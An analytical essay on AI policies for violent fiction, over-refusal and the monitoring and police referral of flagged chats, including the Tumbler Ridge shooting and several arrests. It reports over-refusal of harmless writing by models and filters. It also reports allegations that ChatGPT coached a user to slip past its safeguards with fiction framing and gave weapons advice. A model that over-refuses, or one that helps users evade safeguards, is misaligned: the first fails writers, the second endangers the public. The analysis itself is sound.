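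The answer changes if the model would otherwise have kept her details out of the song. If it now asks, and treats "it's for an album" as permission to include them, the 15 liars get a song with her details that they wouldn't have gotten before. A model can avoid this problem by leaving her parking spot out for everyone, which doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions and would hurt few songs.

OpenAI lets models guess more freely at a user's intent when the risk is suicide. If a user writes that he has lost his job, can't pay the rent and wants to know where to buy rope, the model should respond to the possible danger instead of naming a hardware shop. If the model is wrong, the user gets a kind message he didn't need, which is much easier to forgive than being accused of planning a murder. This approach will still annoy a songwriter who has to keep telling the model that the suicidal man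 in the lyrics is a character.

The October 2026 edition has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it covers how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should shape a model's view of what people intend. If a model has a memory of last week's furious message about a colleague called Darren, that could be evidence of intent that the verse alone doesn't provide. Memory can also mislead, because a crime novelist's history contains many fictional killings. Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance as using context without overgeneralising from it, and complains that many of the new examples are too obvious to help with difficult cases.

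### Anthropic's approach

OpenAI relies mostly on rules, while Anthropic tries to describe a character with good judgement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list refusing to engage with fiction and assuming bad intent on thin evidence among the familiar failures of an over-cautious model in *Claude's Constitution*. They also accept that people can use a story as cover for a harmful request. When someone wants a realistic portrayal of a crime, Claude has to balance the value of the creative work against the chance that somebody will use the information to do harm.

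Anthropic's guidelines suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose the best reply for the whole group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the answer.

This is close to the formula from the start, under which refusing makes sense when p, the probability of real intent, exceeds F / (F + M). Suppose wrongly refusing a harmless writer does 1 unit of harm (F) and giving a dangerous one a better rhyme does 10 (M). The model should then refuse only if p is above 1 in 11, so at the assumed base rate of 1 in 100,000 it should help. For a working recipe for a weapon, suppose M is 1,000,000. The threshold falls to about 1 in a million, which is below the base rate, so the model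 should refuse even though nearly everyone who asks is harmless.

By the same calculation, a fictional label doesn't change the decision about the recipe. If 80% of harmless writers and 50% of dangerous ones say "it's for a story", as in the earlier invented example, the label lowers p from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 160,000, which is still far above the threshold of 1 in a million. The model was going to help with the rhyme anyway. A label like this can change the decision only in cases between those two, where p was already close to the threshold.

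The two companies' positions compare like this:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Violent creative writing | Allowed, with extreme gore only in suitable contexts such as art | Valuable, and refusing fiction as such is a failure |
| Unclear intent | Assume the best and don't interrogate the user | Picture everyone who might send the message |
| Stated bad intent | Refuse, even if the answer would normally be harmless | A reason to refuse help Claude would otherwise give |
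| Working instructions inside a story | Refuse the detailed steps in any context | Weigh them against the creative value, with an absolute ban for weapons of mass destruction |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches differ most in the last row. A thriller writer who wants a plausible burglary may get more detail under Anthropic's approach, if Claude judges that burglars wouldn't learn much from the scene. OpenAI's approach makes it easier to predict where the model will stop. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI's models also have to judge what counts as "detailed", and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* stresses good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

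### A villain's lines

Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude are strict enough to exclude white lies, but the constitution applies them only to *sincere assertions*, in which Claude claims in its own voice that something is true. The honesty rules therefore don't stop Claude from playing a gang boss who says he has shot someone from a car. That is a *performative assertion*, which Claude and the user both know isn't a direct expression of Claude's views. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples.

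When Claude writes "Two shots from the window" as the gang boss, it isn't lying, confessing or recommending drive-by shootings. It has no honesty-based reason to add a disclaimer after the verse. Searle would say that Claude pretends to assert the line without trying to fool anybody, though whether a program can pretend in his sense is a separate question.

OpenAI reaches a similar result by considering what the user expects. In its example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. The model can invent them because "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

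Both versions depend on what the user understands, and a persona doesn't guarantee that understanding. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has named its chatbot Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks Fred whether it does, OpenAI approves of the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." The user asked a real question and would reasonably believe the answer, so by Anthropic's definition the reply looks like a sincere assertion made under a persona's name. Anthropic also lets developers rename its model, but it doesn't let Claude deny being Claude.

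The definition leaves out anyone who sees the lines later. A user can copy the gang boss's verse, swap in a real name and text it to that person, who doesn't know, as Claude and the user did, that it was a performance. In the Roblox case, by contrast, the judge dismissed the charge because the other players understood the game.

Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertions is about honesty. It was not meant to determine whether a villain's lines are safe, so a model misapplies it by treating any content as acceptable because it is performative.

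### When to step out of character

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a good actor who keeps the same values while playing different parts. Two of the constitution's protections for users would require Claude to break character. Whatever the developer's instructions, Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and it should point users to emergency services or basic safety information when someone's life is at risk.

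The word "sincerely" matters because the same question may be either a line in the story or a real question from the user. If a detective in the story asks the gang boss whether he is a robot, the model can stay in character and have the boss take offense. But if a user who has been talking to the same character every night for a month asks whether anyone is really there, the model should answer honestly.

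A line of fictional dialogue can also encourage real violence. Suppose the model plays a gang boss and the user, playing his driver, asks, "Should I do it tonight, boss?" In a story about invented rivals, "Do it" is an ordinary line of dialogue. Now suppose the user was raging about a real man named Darren before the game began, and the rival in the story now has Darren's name and works in Darren's office. "Do it" is still dialogue, but it could also encourage the user to attack Darren. OpenAI bans encouraging illegal acts as well as helping with them, and the boss's words can encourage a user who has stopped treating him as fictional.

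At that point the model should step out of the role-play and ask, in its own voice, about the real Darren. OpenAI's ban on asking about intent needn't prevent this, since the question is meant to find out whether anyone is in danger, and the model has already stopped playing the scene. If Darren turns out to be fine, the model can resume the story later, perhaps with a new name for the rival.

Breaking character can also ruin a story, as when the murderer in a mystery keeps pausing to ask how the user is feeling. Violence in the plot is a poor reason to break character, because crime stories are full of it. Real names, real places and a change in how the user talks about the game are better reasons, and they come up less often.

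### What a performance doesn't change

These rules suggest that, as a general principle, a model does not endorse a line by performing it, but any instructions in the line, or abuse aimed at a real person, still have practical effects. This principle fits some cases better than others.

If a character recites a method for making a poison, the method works as well as it would in a manual. Searle's question about what would count as a mistake helps separate the method from the rest of the story. A reader can't say the poisoner's childhood is wrong, because the author made it up, but a wrong dose is wrong in the real world too. Leaving out the dose also hardly affects the story, since few thriller readers would check it.

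OpenAI's advice for requests that are only partly harmful works for most such scenes. If a user wants to forge a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the model should help with the claim but not the forgery. Similarly, it can give a novelist the tension, the smell of the lab and the chemist's shaking hands while leaving the procedure vague.

Propaganda fits as well, although it doesn't give instructions. In one of OpenAI's examples of a bad reply, the model writes a recruitment pamphlet for the terrorist group ISIS after saying that it doesn't endorse these views. OpenAI comments, "Content is disallowed, even with a disclaimer". The disclaimer may well be true, but a recruiter can easily delete it.

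Abuse is more complicated, because many legitimate jokes and satires are cruel about real people. Users can override OpenAI's default against abuse. When a short, balding computer science professor asks to be roasted, the model should oblige with jokes about his hairline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses the same example to explain that a request to be roasted generally overrides this default, while no request can override hard safety limits. But the model should refuse when a user asks for new taunts to use against a gay boy at school.

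Unlike the boy, the professor agreed to the jokes, but anyone could describe a short, balding colleague and claim to be him. OpenAI evidently knows about this problem, because it handles political requests differently. If a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his vote with arguments tailored to him, OpenAI wants the model to give only general arguments, because otherwise people could get around the rule "by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". It seems willing to accept the risk of false claims for roasts but not for political manipulation. That is reasonable if a misused roast does little harm, as is usually the case.

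A rule against putting real people in violent fiction would be much too broad. Novelists write about presidents being killed, and rappers insult each other by name. The verse in setting B is different because it gives private information about where to find a woman and may reach her phone. Giving the lines to a villain would not make them less frightening to her.

The principle applies even more clearly to actions than to words. More and more models can send email and buy things, and a model playing a gang boss might have access to the user's real accounts. If the boss "sends a message" to a rival and the model sends an actual email, the recipient gets a real threat. OpenAI tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation.

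One reasonable objection is that much of what a fictional chemist could say is already in libraries, so repeating it may have little effect. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument for text that the user pasted in, and for shoplifting, where it lets a model tell shopkeepers which tricks to watch for even though thieves could use the same list. The argument gets weaker as the possible harm grows, because a model also collects scattered facts, explains them and answers follow-up questions.

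### How models behave

Written rules describe how a company wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers for compliance with more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents. For each statement, software wrote prompts to test it, the model answered, and another model from the same developer judged whether the answer complied. The study found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

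Because the test uses the developer's own model as the judge, the developer can't easily dismiss the results by claiming that the judge misapplied its rules. But the test will miss any error that the judge shares with the model being tested. If both treat a villain's lines as endorsement, the judge will approve of a refusal that a novelist would find absurd. The 20% figure covers all kinds of rules, so it is weak evidence about fiction in particular.

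The best-known tests of *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, use alarming words in innocent sentences. XSTest, which includes the question about how to "kill" a computer program, has 250 harmless prompts, some of them about violence in video games or the private details of fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues, who built it, found that Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fully refused 38% of them with its standard instructions. Current models do far better on prompts this simple, but the result still helps explain over-refusal, because the model evidently reacted to a word regardless of its meaning in the sentence.

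Some refusals come from a separate classifier that screens the user's input, rather than from the model. A September 2026 study traced about three quarters of one model's over-refusals on a hard benchmark to such a classifier. If 75 of 100 wrongful refusals came from the classifier, perfectly retraining the model would remove only the other 25. Switching off the classifier would remove at most 75, and probably fewer, because the model might refuse some of those requests itself.

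The finding covers one model and one benchmark, so the proportion could be quite different elsewhere. But it matters to anyone who judges a company by its published rules. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic writes thoughtful rules about villains and trains its model to follow them, a novelist won't benefit when a small filtering program with a cruder definition of violence blocks the request first. The novelist will probably also blame the model for the refusal, because refusals from the model and the filter look much the same.

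There is less evidence on creative writing. An October 2026 benchmark of interactive storytelling found that filters blocked some harmless prompts, and that some of these passed once they were labelled as fictitious. The label should have made no difference, because the prompts were already harmless. Giving weight to it puts writers at a disadvantage if they assume their prompt is obviously fiction and don't label it.

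The prompts behind that result were harmless, so it doesn't show that a label would get a harmful prompt through. A filter could give the label some weight in doubtful cases and none when the text contains a working recipe. Testing that would take matched pairs, with the same label on a harmless scene and on a scene containing such a recipe.

### The cost of each mistake

Wrongful refusals are a small annoyance for most writers, but they fall repeatedly on the same people. A cookery columnist may never see one, while a crime novelist, a horror writer or a teenager who writes drill could get several a week, over material that any bookshop sells. If each request has a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal, a writer who sends 50 requests for one story has about a 64% chance of at least one, assuming the refusals are independent. In practice they probably aren't, because a filter that blocks one draft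 of a chapter will tend to block the next draft too.

Writers also adapt to filters. Some will tone down the violence, which makes their villains tamer, and others will start every request by saying it is fiction. The second habit makes the label weaker evidence in one respect, because a missing label may then reflect a writer's experience with filters more than his intent.

Anyone can label a request as fiction, including a person who wants to use the answer outside the story. This hardly matters for a verse about a shooting, which gives a dangerous user very little, but it matters a great deal for a working recipe for something harmful. That is a good reason to judge the recipe by what a reader could do with it, while letting the villain be as nasty as the plot requires.

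## What companies and schools did with flagged conversations

After software flags a conversation, the company must decide what to do about the user, usually knowing little beyond what the user typed. A handful of these decisions have become public, mostly through arrests and through lawsuits and press reports that followed a mass shooting in Canada.

### From a flag to the police

In OpenAI's review chain, software flags a chat and trained staff decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or investigate further. OpenAI says it needs people for this because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Some of the tools don't interpret text at all. *Hash-matching*, for example, compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be harmful, so it can find a copied image but not a newly written verse.

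When OpenAI bans a user for violence, it usually tells no one else. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, and the company tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

Both adjectives matter. If a man writes that he'll kill his brother once their mother is dead, he may well mean it, but the risk isn't imminent. A promise to sink the navy tonight names a time but isn't credible. OpenAI's post doesn't define either word, and it mentions "structured criteria" for assessing risk without listing them, so outsiders can't check how a reviewer would apply them to a murder ballad.

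OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes the reviewers as a "small team" with the authority to ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's story about the team begins with Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. Writers include titles, stage names and notes saying "this is a song" for their readers, but someone who uses a chatbot like a diary may not think he has any. A private draft of a murder story could therefore contain fewer signs that it is fiction than the published version.

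### Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a teenager named Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged her posts. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some read the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to, but OpenAI banned her account.

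On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a rural town in British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Police identified the suspect as Van Rootselaar, whom they found dead at the town's secondary school, apparently from a self-inflicted injury.

Sixteen days later, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She wrote that in June the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT and may have made her harder for OpenAI to follow.

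Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported in April that families of several victims had sued OpenAI. Later complaints, described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), allege that OpenAI's investigations team found that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigations team in the June debate.

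No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the reviewers recognised the danger and somebody else made the decision, so Tumbler Ridge is weaker evidence than it first appears that reviewers can't recognise a dangerous text. If OpenAI's account is right, trained people read the same posts and disagreed in good faith. Better criteria might help people who disagree about a text, but they wouldn't stop an executive from ignoring the result.

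Much of the other evidence was outside the chats. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns from it. She had posted pictures of herself at a gun range and claimed to have made a bullet cartridge with a 3D printer. She had also built a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that the simulated shooting was set in a shopping mall.

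A referral would have combined what the police knew about the guns with what OpenAI knew about the scenarios, which is the best argument that OpenAI should have made one. It is much harder to say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already taken guns out of the house once, and the shooting came eight months after the ban.

### Were the scenarios fiction?

The public record doesn't establish that OpenAI mistook a plan for a story. The Wall Street Journal calls the June posts "scenarios" and doesn't say whether Van Rootselaar presented them as stories, fantasies or plans. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention fiction.

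Later accounts of her chats do mention fiction. In September, The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) described a new Mother Jones article, which said ChatGPT itself had told her how to get around its safeguards by framing violent content as fictional. The article did not describe its sources. In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) relayed another media report, which alleged that ChatGPT had engaged in graphic violent fantasies and given her advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories.

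The most specific claim comes from Mark Stacey, whose wife, an educational assistant at the school, was among the dead. Stacey alleges in an amended complaint that in the months before the attack, Van Rootselaar repeatedly prompted ChatGPT to write stories in which she committed gun violence. According to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026), one depicted a mass shooting in a mall. OpenAI had banned her first account eight months before the attack, so the stories could have come from either account, and they may not be the posts that OpenAI's staff argued about in June.

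More may come out, since Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that OpenAI lost its attempt to keep the conversations private. For now, there are allegations that some of the shooter's violent chats were fiction, but no public evidence that the flagged ones were.

If Stacey's account is accurate, the stories don't fit neatly into any of the settings used so far. ChatGPT wrote the text, as it does for the gang boss in setting D, but the killer in the stories was the user. People often put themselves into stories, usually to live out harmless fantasies, and many unhappy teenagers presumably imagine worse. Nobody has measured how much more often dangerous people ask for such stories than other people do, so the likelihood ratio for such a request is unknown.

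The alleged questions about weapons parts would be easier to interpret, because a story seldom needs working instructions. A user who asks for both gives a reviewer a reason for concern that the story alone doesn't.

The claim that ChatGPT recommended the fictional frame also matters. The phrase "this is for a novel" is normally evidence that the user is at least thinking about a novel, but not if she added it because the model suggested it as a way past a refusal. If models often give this advice, the label becomes less informative for all users, including honest novelists.

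### Dropping the target, the means and the time

O’Leary told the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence even when the risk is imminent. She wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 "if it were discovered today".

The new criteria may predate the attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining them with outside experts "several months" before her letter, which came 16 days after the shooting. She doesn't mention anyone rechecking the accounts OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. Such a review would have been one way to apply the new criteria to Van Rootselaar's first account before the attack.

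A reviewer who refers writers to the police only if they mention a target, a means and a time will refer few innocent people but miss many dangerous ones, because someone planning an attack has no need to tell a chatbot when it will happen. In the earlier invented example, two filters left about 1,081 writers, 81 of them dangerous. Suppose that 20 of the dangerous writers and 2 of the harmless ones mention all three details. The strict rule produces 22 referrals, 20 of them correct. A looser rule that picks out 60 dangerous writers and 100 harmless ones would refer 40 more dangerous people and 98 more harmless ones.

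Whether that is a good trade depends on what the police do next. Many people would accept a short, polite conversation at the door in exchange for 40 more warnings, but 98 more arrests would be harder to justify.

OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who rereads those chats knows that the user went on to kill. In Dunbar's experiment on lyrics and verdicts, people who believed a defendant was guilty were more likely to treat his lyrics as a confession. A reviewer who knows that a user became a killer could read the user's old chats the same way.

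A fairer test would mix the June conversations with several hundred from other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content, and give them all to reviewers who didn't recognise hers. The new criteria would look impressive if the reviewers picked out her account and only ten others. If they picked out half the accounts, including hers, OpenAI could truthfully say that it would refer her today, but only because it would refer so many banned users.

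### Referrals that led to arrests

OpenAI reported Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida, to the FBI after he told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that he recorded her hobbies and the places she went. He wrote that he would wait with flowers in the car park of her gym, and would shoot her and then himself if she rejected him.

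Zhou's messages are close to setting B without the verse, since he named a real woman, described where to find her, and gave no sign that he was writing fiction. He had also called and texted her repeatedly outside the chat. Police can check a report like this by asking the woman whether he has been contacting her, but they have nobody to ask about a general fantasy involving a crowd. This is a practical reason for a company to treat a real, identifiable target as important.

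He pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and making written threats to kill. Under the plea deal, he received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, but no prison sentence and no felony record. The plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but not whether he would have shot her.

Even in this unusually clear case, Zhou may have made up some of what he typed. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and The Asia Business Daily mentions photographs of weapons that he sent to his former girlfriend, but his lawyer says he owned no guns. If the lawyer is right, a frightening text contained a false boast, as rap verses often do, and the referral was still justified because of what Zhou was doing to his former girlfriend.

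In the other Florida case, Carli Heller allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. According to the county sheriff, she admitted to using Claude like a diary. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that monitoring software flagged the chat, an employee read it, and Anthropic judged the threat credible and informed the local police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat, a second-degree felony. News reports don't mention a conviction, so the charge remains an allegation.

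Calling a chatbot a diary isn't a claim to be writing fiction, and nothing in the report suggests that Heller had invented a character. But people write things in diaries that they never intend to do, because they expect no one to read them. Her remark could mean that she was venting or that she was being unusually honest.

Wilkins's report mentions no evidence outside the chats, such as a gun, a visit to the building or a message to anyone there. The police may have such evidence but not have released it. Based on what is public, the case against Heller depends much more on her text than the case against Zhou did.

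Rijo reports that a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer spent 54 days in custody. Police accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer left custody in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

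Rijo doesn't say that the farmer was playing a role, but for anyone who was, the user's messages alone would be dangerously misleading. Suppose a model running a crime game tells the player that his boss has handed him a gun and asks whether he will go through with it. The player answers, "Yes, tonight, and the kid too if he's home." Without the model's message, this nasty move in a game looks like a confession to a planned murder. OpenAI's reviewers read the surrounding conversation before they refer anyone to the police, who need it for the same reason.

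| User | What the user allegedly typed | Reported evidence outside the chat | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darren Zhou, ChatGPT | A plan to shoot his former girlfriend at her gym | Repeated calls and texts to her | Guilty plea and probation |
| Carli Heller, Claude | A plan to attack a sheriff's office | None | Charged, with no reported conviction |
| Farmer in Brazil, ChatGPT | Plans to kill his son and attack police | None | 54 days in custody, denies guilt |

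None of the three appears to have claimed that the words were part of a song, story or game. These arrests are therefore weak evidence of how well companies recognise fiction, and better evidence of what companies do when a user seems to speak as himself.

### A pupil who said he was trolling

Schools also monitor pupils' chats, using software on the computers they hand out. Gizmodo's *Teen Arrested After Asking ChatGPT How to Kill His Friend, Police Say* describes a 13-year-old in DeLand, Florida, who allegedly asked ChatGPT "how to kill my friend in the middle of class". A monitoring system run by the company Gaggle flagged the question, and police soon interviewed him. He told them he was "just trolling" a friend who had annoyed him. They arrested him and booked him into the county jail, but Gizmodo could not find out the charge.

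The boy had not written a story or a song, so the usual signs of fiction were missing. A joke between friends is recognizable mostly from the setting, such as who is sitting next to whom and who is laughing, but the software had only the question.

An alert was reasonable. The boy named a place, described a real person and asked for a method, and weak evidence can justify a check that only requires taking one student out of class. An arrest does much more harm to a 13-year-old, so it needs stronger evidence, and Gizmodo mentions no weapon or preparation that would make his explanation less believable. The sheriff's office complained of "another 'joke' that created an emergency on campus". The complaint about disruption is fair, but it more or less accepts that the boy was joking.

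Gaggle says it filters web use for keywords and gives staff screen captures for context. Gizmodo presumes that "kill" is one of the keywords. Such a filter could wrongly flag an essay on *Macbeth* or a short story for an English class. According to Gizmodo, the Associated Press found that many of Gaggle's alerts are false alarms.

Schools can discover such mistakes more easily than AI companies can. A teacher knows that she set an essay on *Macbeth*, and a counsellor may know that two boys have been teasing each other since September. OpenAI's reviewers have nobody like that to ask. But these staff can only help if the school asks them before the police arrive. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the Associated Press that Gaggle "has routinized law enforcement access and presence in students' lives", including at home.

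Gaggle says pupils should expect no privacy on school technology. A pupil whose only computer belongs to the school therefore can't draft a violent story in private, and may reasonably decide to write about something else.

### Ignoring the reason for asking

OpenAI has also introduced some limits that don't require its model to judge intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even if that detail is elsewhere online. It won't reconstruct an attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how he got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Users can still ask about an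 attack's effect on its victims and its warning signs.

A model that ignores the user's reason can't be fooled by a false one. If Van Rootselaar did learn to call her requests fiction, this sort of rule would stop that from working for the material it covers. But it would also block people whose reasons are true, such as a novelist writing about a real massacre or a student comparing how newspapers covered two of them, and they would have to go to a library instead. An attacker could do the same, so the rule looks more like a refusal to help somebody dwell on the facts than a way of keeping them secret.

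The limits cover real attacks, and Constantin doesn't say how they apply to invented ones, so a crime writer who makes up a massacre may be unaffected. ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even when a question seems harmless. A sixteen-year-old writing about a museum robbery, for example, won't get practical details about the alarm from ChatGPT.

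### Notes carried from one chat to the next

OpenAI is trying to use more context, so that a model asked for a violent verse can take account of the user's furious message about Darren last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier messages that a specially trained model writes for use in later chats. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

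The company tested these updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations. When the warning signs were spread over several chats, the rate of safe responses from ChatGPT's default model at the time improved by 52% for harm to others and 39% for suicide and self-harm. Within one long chat, it improved by 16% for harm to others and 50% for suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 52% is hard to interpret. If it is a relative increase, it could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. In the first case, the model would still usually fail. OpenAI also wrote the tests, decided which responses counted as safe, and chose deliberately difficult cases, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT responds appropriately to ordinary users.

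For fiction, the quality of the notes matters at least as much. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. For the example verse, "User described shooting a man from a car" would be accurate enough, but it would leave out that the user was writing a song. The fictional frame is often a single line at the top of a chat, so it is easily lost in a summary. A later model could then treat the rapper's next verse as another warning sign.

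A better note would say that the user asked for help with a rap verse whose narrator shoots someone. OpenAI found that, in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries. But most everyday chats don't involve violent fiction, and the company reports no separate result for people who write it.

### Two hundred referrals and no error rate

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, or a little more than two a day. The company says they are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo points out that it supports this claim with links to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a cyberstalking case in Florida. OpenAI doesn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or whether the total is rising.

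OpenAI chooses to publish some detailed counts. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, 28 emergency requests, and 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation. The company volunteered information about possible violence more often in three months than governments made content or emergency requests in the previous six months.

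It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, it hasn't committed to any particular figures. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to publish how often its flags or referrals for violence are wrong.

The cases that reach the news can't fill this gap, because they are the ones that ended in an attack or an arrest. The public probably never hears about it when police visit a horror writer and find no threat, or when software misses a man who was serious but later changed his mind. A reader who knows only the Tumbler Ridge and Zhou cases could easily conclude that violent chats usually come from violent people.

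Referrals are also hard to evaluate. If the police visit a man and he never attacks anybody, he may have been harmless all along, or the visit may have stopped him. It would therefore be wrong to count all such cases as false alarms or all of them as successes.

A company could still publish some helpful figures, such as how many conversations its software flagged, how many of those its reviewers dismissed, how many led to a ban or referral, and how many banned users won their appeals. Police could report how often, after a referral, they found a weapon or other preparation, or a person who had been threatened. Reviewers could also read a random sample of chats that the software didn't flag, to estimate roughly what it misses. But the sample would need to be huge to contain even one real plan, and reviewers would have to read many innocent people's private writing to find it.

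These numbers would separate fiction from other harmless text only if the company recorded which flagged texts were fiction. Adding one box to the review form for stories, songs and role-play would show how much of the queue is fiction.

### Privacy and safety

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes individuals and families. Some users are more likely to suffer that distress than others. Users who write about killing include crime novelists and people in a mental-health crisis, and those in crisis may find it much harder than the novelists to explain themselves to a police officer.

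Privacy can also improve safety. Someone frightened by his own thoughts may tell a chatbot before he tells anyone else, and the chatbot can then try to calm him and direct him to help. Anyone who has read about Heller has a reason to keep such thoughts to himself. A user who is really planning an attack has the same reason, and he can move to another service or run a freely available model on his own computer, where no company reads the chats. Monitoring will therefore tend to catch people who are careless, desperate or unaware of it.

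The case for monitoring is that some of those people are dangerous. A friend who hears a man say that he plans to shoot his former girlfriend can ask whether he means it and can warn her, but if he tells only a chatbot, nobody will know unless the company acts. The company doesn't have to be certain that he means it, because the police can check things that it can't, such as a record of earlier visits to the house.

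The victims' families allege that OpenAI kept quiet about Van Rootselaar out of self-interest. Global News reports that, in their lawsuits, they claim warning the RCMP would have set a precedent requiring the company to notify the authorities every time its safety team identified a user planning real violence. This motive is an allegation, though the workload it describes is plausible. That workload would be an odd reason for silence, since a company that finds many users planning violence has more need of a referral team than one that finds few.

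Police can look into two reports a day from one company, spread over several countries. If every AI company lowered its reporting threshold after the next attack, the police would need more staff too. Officers would spend more of their time investigating songwriters, and their response to a serious report could be delayed.

Companies can also warn people other than the police. Constantin reports that since July, parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent is often the best available judge of persona speech, because they may recognise the murderer in a conversation as the villain of a fantasy series the teenager has been writing since primary school. But the alert could backfire if the parent is the person the teenager is writing about.
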